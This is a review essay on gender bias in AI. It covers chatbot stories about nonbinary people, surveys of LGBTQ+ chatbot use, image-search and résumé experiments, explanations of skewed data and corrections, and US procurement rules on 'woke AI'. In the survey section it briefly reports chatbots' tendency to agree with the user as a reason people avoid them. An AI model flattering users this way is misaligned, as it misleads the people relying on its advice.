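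ChatGPT consistently used "they" for the nonbinary characters and would have done well on a test of pronouns, but nonbinary and trans participants called the stories condescending, stereotyped and written from a cisgender point of view. One said that a story about job applications reduced a nonbinary person to a struggle over gender. The team's count supports this complaint, since the most common challenge for nonbinary characters was being misgendered, with 13 mentions in 40 stories, while for male characters it was unemployment, with eight.

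Many of the cisgender participants also noticed the focus on identity, though two of the men saw nothing wrong with the stories. Nonbinary and trans participants' reactions also varied, and one found a story inauthentic but not necessarily offensive. Some of them liked the lack of gendered assumptions in the stories about "a person", while three were offended by the lack of diversity. ChatGPT had used "she" in 22 of these 40 stories, "he" in 15 and no pronoun in three, but never "they".

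The stories came from the free version of ChatGPT in February 2024, which newer models have since replaced. Each participant also saw all four versions of one story, which made differences easier to notice than for someone who asks for a single story.

### Why people use or avoid chatbots

A more recent survey found that some LGBTQ+ people turn to chatbots because they expect less prejudice from them than from the people around them. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people in 17 countries in August and September 2026 about using chatbots for advice on relationships, mental health, and gender or sexual health. The table gives results for three groups, with group sizes worked out from the published percentages.

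| Group | People | Feel positive about chatbots | Use one at least daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans | 21 | 33.3% | 61.9% |
| Other LGBTQ+ | 40 | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| Everyone else | 12 | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Trans respondents were much less positive than the other groups, but few people in the survey gave social bias in the model as a reason to avoid chatbots. Privacy, wrong answers, and a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user were more common reasons. One trans man feared that a chatbot might pass information to a government that was tracking trans people.

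Many respondents described chatbots as unbiased, neutral or objective. A lesbian in a rural, religious area, who was considering whether to identify as nonbinary, said she would be more comfortable asking a chatbot than a person who might be prejudiced. Her judgement is consistent with the audits, because she was comparing the chatbot with her neighbours and not with a standard of equal treatment. A chatbot that an audit finds biased can still be the best source of advice someone has. A user who believes that a chatbot is neutral may be less likely to notice its bias.

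With only 21 trans respondents, the exact percentages are unreliable, but a larger survey found a similar pattern. *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (Haimson, 2025) describes a survey of more than 700 people in the United States. Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes toward AI, and trans people as a whole were significantly more negative than cisgender people. Among cisgender people, women were more negative than men. Black participants were more positive than white participants, even though earlier research has documented racial bias in AI systems, so a group's attitude toward AI is not a reliable measure of how well the systems treat it.

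Haimson told the University of Michigan that people who are wary of AI have often encountered systems that misidentify or exclude them. That is plausible, but the survey asked about general attitudes, so it cannot show what caused them. Avoiding AI could also make people more negative about it. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer American artists who did not use generative AI, raises this possibility about its participants.

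### Image searches and beliefs about jobs

Experiments can test effects that people may not notice in themselves. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) began by measuring how gendered online images are. They collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to label the faces as female or male. A word's score is men's share of the faces minus women's share, so it runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men).

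For 685 occupations, the average score was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in US workforce statistics, which means men were about 57.5% of the faces but 54% of the workers. For text, the team used word embeddings trained on Google News, and the average was zero. The text comparison is less exact because an embedding's score measures association rather than a share of people.

The team then ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom finished it. One group looked up 22 occupations on Google Images and uploaded a picture for each, another looked them up on Google News and uploaded a description for each, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, again from −1 to 1.

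The researchers compared the strength of these associations, regardless of which gender they favoured, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest possible). Associations were on average 0.06 stronger in the image group than in the text and control groups, which hardly differed from each other. This effect is small, but it was larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model", for example, was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

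Random assignment makes this good evidence that searching for images strengthened the associations people reported. But participants gave each rating right after choosing a picture, so some may have been describing the picture more than a settled belief.

Participants also took an Implicit Association Test that paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed more bias than the control group, by 0.11 on the test's scale, but the difference between the image and text groups could have been due to chance. Three days later, only the image group still showed significantly more bias than the control group. This is the only sign of a lasting effect, and Guilbeault and colleagues call the test's results suggestive because its scores were less stable across their studies than the direct ratings.

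### Changing the share of women in the results

In that experiment, participants chose their own pictures, so the researchers did not control how many women each person saw. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) controlled this in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*. They showed 130 Americans image results for four jobs that few people know, such as peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter). Each participant saw results with 90% men for some jobs and equal numbers of women and men for others. These proportions came from real Google searches for the word "person", which returned about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey and an even mix in Iceland and Finland.

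Before seeing the pictures, most participants thought a worker in each job was more likely to be a man. Afterwards, they thought a woman was more likely in 58% of cases if the pictures showed equal numbers of women and men, but in 31% if they showed mostly men. Participants then chose between a female and a male applicant for each job. The published results imply that they chose the woman about 25 percentage points more often after seeing the even mix than after seeing mostly men. In two further experiments, pictures in which 70% of the people were women led participants to favour women.

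This is stronger evidence that the gender mix itself affects judgements, because the researchers varied it and chose unfamiliar jobs. Using unfamiliar jobs probably also made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary life, since someone who has never heard of a peruker has little information except the pictures, while most people have met several nurses. Nobody was hired, and employers usually know far more about applicants than these participants did.

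### Younger women and older men

Pictures can also distort how old women and men seem. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos. Women looked younger than men across the collections, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. In pictures of celebrities whose real ages were known, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on the film site IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

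The team then repeated the image-search experiment with 459 Americans, who estimated the average age of people in each occupation. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Comparisons with the control group give a smaller gap of about 2.4 years, with estimates 1.75 years lower after a woman's picture and 0.64 years higher after a man's.

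Another analysis, which adjusted for differences between occupations and between participants, found a smaller effect. In the control group, participants thought that people in occupations they associated with women were 2.15 years younger. In the image group, the gap between uploads of women and men was 0.84 years wider. The image search seems to have added to an existing belief, but participants chose the pictures themselves. Someone who already thought of an occupation as young may have been more likely to pick a young woman, so the images may not account for all of the 0.84 years.

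Participants in the control group also gave lower ideal hiring ages for occupations they associated with women. They had not searched for pictures of workers, so this shows a preference they already had.

The same study found the age pattern in résumés written by GPT-4o mini in June 2024. The team requested 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using women's and men's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. On average, the invented applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience than those with men's names.

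The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100 and generally gave older applicants higher scores. Each extra year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than a woman's, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. The earlier résumé experiments gave women and men equal qualifications, so they could not detect whether a model generates résumés with less experience for women.

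An applicant who uses a chatbot to write a résumé would normally supply the dates and jobs, and could correct any the model made up. The risk is greater when someone asks for an example of a typical candidate and treats it as realistic. The study did not test whether people do this, and neither it nor the image experiments observed real hiring decisions, so there is still little evidence that these skews have kept anyone from getting a job.

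## Social and technical explanations of the bias

Training experiments show that changing the data or the method can change a model's bias, but they do not show how the data and methods became skewed. Researchers, campaigners and officials have offered six main explanations. Several may be true at once, because omission, stereotyping and erasure may have different causes.

### Data as a mirror of society

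The most familiar explanation is that models learn from people and repeat their biases. UN Women's *Artificial Intelligence and gender equality* (2024) describes AI as a mirror of society's gender bias. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni made the same argument at an event described in UN Women's *HeForShe summit discusses gender bias in AI* (2023).

C-Fam, a conservative campaign group, also starts from the premise that models are trained on human writing. But in July 2026 it said that the models are arguably only reflecting reality, and that UN Women wants to rewrite that reality.

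Some of the gender associations in models follow real differences between women and men and change along with them, as would be expected if models reflected reality. In word embeddings, the gender associations of occupations followed women's share of the workers in each occupation and changed as more women took those jobs.

Real gender differences in employment don't fully explain the bias. Several image generators show a far smaller share of women among scientists and men among nurses than the real workforce has, and people's stereotypes about a job predicted its gender association in word embeddings better than the gender makeup of its workforce did.

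A more defensible version is that models mirror what people write and photograph, which is not a random sample of what people do. This fits the evidence that the skew in some image models is closely related to the skew in LAION-400M. It is harder to explain why some language models make most workers in their stories women, unless something later in training reverses the skew.

In the King's College London report *When AI Met Gender*, Seo and Chung add that models can amplify the bias they absorb and create a vicious cycle. The image-search experiments support one step of this cycle, since participants' beliefs shifted after they saw skewed pictures. They did not test whether people whose beliefs shift in this way go on to produce more skewed data for the next model.

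### Men as the default person

Caroline Criado Perez (2019), in *Invisible Women*, argues that because societies see men as the standard human being, people treat data about men as data about everyone and leave women out without deciding to.

Men may also write more of the training text than women do. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) note that OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit, and that a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls.

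Unlike the mirror explanation, this one predicts a shortage of women even where the real numbers of women and men are equal. Garg and colleagues found this in their embeddings. The explanation also fits translation systems' use of masculine forms for jobs without a gender stereotype, and the shortage of women in Dolma's sentences about occupations.

This explanation fits images less well. The numbers of women and men are much closer to equal in LAION-400M. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated mostly women when asked for a person, and GPT Image 1.5's default gender changed with the wording of the prompt.

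The evidence about writers is also thinner than that about subjects, because most of the dataset audits counted the people mentioned in a text rather than its writers. Men could write most of the web and still often write about women. Comparing pages by women and men within one corpus would help to separate the two causes, but Lucy and colleagues reasonably chose not to guess the gender of website owners.

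### Categories that leave people out

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, traces the bias to the idea of gender that engineers start from rather than to the data. In this "folk" model, gender is binary, fixed for life and visible in the body. A system built on it has no category for nonbinary people and will tend to misclassify trans people, however many photographs it is trained on.

Keyes read 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. Of these, 55 treated gender as binary, 42 as unchangeable and 35 as physical. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a picture labelled "female" showed "a man in a wig" and did not consider that the person might be trans.

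Keyes then examined 12 papers that used such software to study people, mostly on social media. None mentioned trans people or any limit to the software's definition of gender. One compared the software's results with users' own descriptions of themselves. The software classified 82% of the people who called themselves a "girl", "wife" or "mother" as female, and 86% of those who used words such as "husband" as male. It therefore contradicted the self-descriptions of roughly one person in six, even among people who fit its two categories.

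Research on gender bias often makes the same assumption. In *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) reviewed two groups of papers on gender bias in language technology, 176 in total.

| | 126 papers collected in 2020 | 50 papers from 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only women and men | 118 | 41 |
| Never clearly define gender | 62 | 24 |
| Go beyond cisgender women and men | 1 | 7 |

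The figure of over 93% applies only to the first group, though other researchers quote it for all 176 papers. The share was 82% in the second group and about 90% in the two combined.

Devinney and colleagues also found that the assumption could persist even when no one defended it. One team treated gender as binary to stay compatible with existing datasets, but insisted that it was not rejecting nonbinary gender. Other researchers used lists of words "gendered by definition", including "uterus" and "penis", or called "he gave birth" meaningless, although some trans men give birth.

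These reviews show how researchers think, but they don't show how the researchers' software behaves. The link between the two is certain for nonbinary people, because a face classifier with two labels has no correct label for them. It is less direct for trans women and men. The folk model predicts errors for both groups, but it doesn't explain why four commercial services misclassified trans men more than twice as often as trans women.

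The explanation also applies better to classifiers than to language models, which learn words without a fixed list of genders. Language models handled "xe" poorly partly because the word is rare. Some newer models have largely overcome this problem, though nobody has shown that the developers of these models changed their idea of gender.

### Who builds the systems

UN Women also blames the make-up of the industry. In *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* (June 2026), it reports that women make up 30% of the global AI workforce and argues that the gap between designers and users compounds the bias. According to its *AI & Gender Equality*, women hold 16% of AI research roles.

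UN Women cites no study that links the make-up of a team to bias in its product. Its headline figure is that 44% of 133 AI systems showed gender bias, and 26% showed both gender and racial bias. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* attributes the figure to the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership. The figure depends on how the researchers chose the 133 systems, so it is not an estimate for AI in general, and it does not cover who built them.

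In an experiment reported in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 AI engineers build programs that predict people's mathematics scores, and randomly varied the data and instructions each engineer received. Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. The team found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions from engineers in different groups improved the results.

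This is evidence against the idea that hiring a woman is enough to make a program fairer, but it supports mixed teams for a different reason. However, the engineers worked alone on a set task, whereas in a company someone also decides what to build, whom to test it on and whether a fault should delay its release.

Experience may matter most in those decisions. Buolamwini and Gebru measured errors on darker-skinned women when three companies had published no such figures. Keyes, who is trans, knew of only one other trans researcher when entering the field. This scarcity may help explain why so many papers overlooked trans people. These cases show that outsiders noticed problems insiders had missed, but they do not show that more diverse teams would have prevented those problems.

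The bias of a company's products can also change faster than its workforce does. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 showed mostly women in nearly every job auditors tried, while the company's later GPT Image 1.5 showed mostly men when asked for a person. The prompts differed, but staffing alone is unlikely to explain such a reversal.

### Cheap data at scale

Bender and colleagues offer an economic explanation. Copying web pages costs far less than checking them, so developers collect far more text than anyone can read. The size of the collection makes it seem to include everyone, even though people with poor internet access, or whom harassment has driven off a website, contribute little. Filters such as C4's blocklist can remove still more people's writing. Bender and colleagues urge developers to budget for documentation from the start and to collect only as much as they can document.

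If these explanations are right, a larger dataset will not dilute abusive material, and faults will persist because nobody has checked for them. LAION's larger dataset did have a higher rate of hateful alt text, though a looser filter may explain this. Slurs remained among the labels of Tiny Images until outsiders audited it.

Small, carefully made collections can also be skewed. The face benchmark IJB-A had few darker-skinned women, and male animals outnumber female ones in children's books even though editors read every word. Cheap data collection therefore explains why faults go unnoticed better than it explains why they so often favour men.

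More data can also help the people the web mentions least. Training on more text may be one reason newer models handle neopronouns better.

### Corrections that create new skews

None of these five explanations easily accounts for models that favour women or avoid gender. Several research teams suspect that developers caused these patterns by trying to remove older biases. Chen and colleagues propose this explanation for stories in which most workers are now women, and Walsh proposes it for animal stories that contain almost no female characters.

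If this account is right, a skew should change between the base model and the assistant, and change most in the situations developers thought to test. DALL-E 3 provides the clearest evidence, because auditors could read the instructions that OpenAI's software added to their prompts. Olmo 3 also wrote about more women after post-training. Kotek and colleagues' rewriting test fits this account too, since the models dropped "he" for some men but not for men in stereotypically male jobs.

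Post-training cannot be the whole cause, though, because Olmo 3's base model already over-represented women compared with their share of the workforce. Models' harsher treatment of men could also come from human attitudes in the training text, which a correction might have strengthened.

Outsiders can test this explanation only when developers release a copy of the model from each stage of training, as the developers of Olmo do. Most companies publish neither these copies nor the instructions that guide their corrections.

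### Who is harmed, and how

Even a correct explanation does not settle what developers should change. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never clearly define bias or explain whom it harms or why it is wrong. According to Devinney and colleagues' summary of the review, the methods in these papers also fit poorly with the reasons given for them.

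When a model associates nurses with women, the harm depends on how the model is used. A translation system can misgender a male nurse. Software that decides who sees a job advertisement could keep men from learning of a vacancy, and the same association in a picture book might shape what children think nurses look like. These harms affect different people and require different tests, and a single association score measures none of them.

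One workshop on gender bias asked every research team for a "bias statement" that stated which harms its work addressed and who suffered them. Reviewers from the humanities and social sciences assessed the statements. Devinney and colleagues want researchers to define gender just as explicitly, because a paper about harm to "women" may or may not include trans women.

### Workforce figures, equal shares or neither

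People who want models to match the workforce argue that showing half of all plumbers as women gives a false impression of the trade and could hide the barriers that keep women out of it. Those who prefer equal shares of women and men reply that copying today's proportions helps to preserve them. Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiment with image results supports this reply.

Both standards are hard to apply in practice. If 70% of the people in an occupation are men, a model that always shows the likelier gender will show only men. To match the workforce, it would have to show a woman in three out of ten pictures, and someone who asked for only one picture couldn't tell whether it did. Both standards also usually leave out nonbinary people.

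Avoiding gender looks like a way out of the dispute, but in the animal stories it seems to have removed mainly female characters.

Devinney and colleagues suggest choosing a measure to fit its purpose. Measures that compare groups suit questions of representation, while measures that compare individuals suit decisions such as hiring. This removes much of the disagreement. Two applicants with the same qualifications should get the same score, whatever share of the profession is female. How many engineers are women is a factual question, and the right pronouns for a person are the ones that person states.

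The remaining case is the open request, such as one for a story or a picture with no gender specified. Devinney and colleagues ask what an unbiased system would look like in an unbiased world, and what one looks like in this world. Someone who answers only the first question will tend to favour showing genders in equal shares. The second has no agreed answer, which is a reason to let users choose the gender, as some translation software already does.

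### More inclusion, or less classification

Keyes rejects the idea that automatic gender recognition can be fixed by adding trans people to its data. Some researchers have done this, and Keyes accepts that they succeeded in a technical sense. But the software still sorts people into categories, and no list of categories could cover every nonbinary identity. More fundamentally, it assigns a gender from outside, whereas being trans means that a person's own knowledge of their gender takes priority over what others assign. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system of this kind, used without consent, "a contradiction in terms".

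Keyes argues that errors that fall mainly on one group are discrimination, and that trans people already face such errors almost everywhere else. This is a reply to the possible defence that every system makes errors and that trans people are a small part of the population.

The errors can also be dangerous. Researchers have proposed using the software at the doors of toilets and changing rooms to alert staff when someone of the "wrong" gender enters. In 2018 this was only a proposal, but staff who received such an alert might demand identity papers, turn the person away or call the police. Keyes expects the risk to be greatest for trans women of colour, who already face more police violence and whose faces such software classifies less accurately. Milder uses soon followed. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* describes ticket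 machines in Berlin that used gender recognition to give women a discount on International Women's Day.

More accurate gender recognition would still be dangerous, because software that could reliably tell who is trans would make it easier to track trans people. Keyes advises designers not to build gender recognition at all, and to ask whether a product needs information about gender. A shop can recommend clothes based on a customer's past choices, and a researcher can ask people to describe themselves.

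The argument is strong against software that infers a stranger's gender, but it does not apply to every kind of inclusion, because some systems rely instead on what people have said about themselves. A language model trained on more sentences with "xe" can use the pronoun correctly for someone who has stated it, without identifying anyone. More medical data on trans patients could improve their diagnoses without software guessing their gender, though the records would need protection.

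### Correction as political bias

Some critics consider attempts to correct gender bias to be biased themselves. The US government adopted this view on 23 July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) quotes his complaint about "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

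The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

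Gender is central to the order's definition of DEI, which covers distorting facts about sex, manipulating how the sexes appear in a model's output, discriminating by sex, and incorporating concepts such as "transgenderism" and "unconscious bias". Its examples include an image generator, apparently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and a model that told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

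The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public. It also doesn't specify whether a model may use a trans person's pronouns. If a user asks the model to use them, the exception for user-prompted judgments seems to allow it, but a cautious company might avoid the subject.

Officials have since turned the order into contract terms. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and expires after two years unless the office extends it. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts on political topics. Researchers also use paired prompts to measure gender bias.

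Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. The disputed points included the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency then softened the clause, which now mostly omits that phrase and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time.

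The order remains in effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October 2026 that informs military buyers that compliance is mandatory and provides model contract language.

Critics object to both the method and the aim. Hickok (2026) argues that the budget office's memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The government's right to run its own tests partly answers this, but the outcome will depend on which tests it chooses. UN Women wants governments to move in the opposite direction and calls for gender equality at every stage of an AI system's development. By its count, only 24 of 138 countries mention gender in a national AI strategy.

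The audits support part of the order's complaint. With its hidden instructions, DALL-E 3 showed mostly women as chief executives, although most American chief executives are men. But the audits also undermine the idea that an uncorrected model is neutral. Developers already shape a model when they choose which pages to keep in its training data, and Stable Diffusion's pictures of scientists show too few women. Correcting those pictures towards the real share of women would make the model more accurate, which is the standard the order sets.

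However, a request for a picture of a scientist is not a factual question, so accuracy alone cannot determine what the model should show. The order's exception for judgments that users can readily see offers a partial compromise, because a company could keep a visible correction and users who consider it political could reject it.
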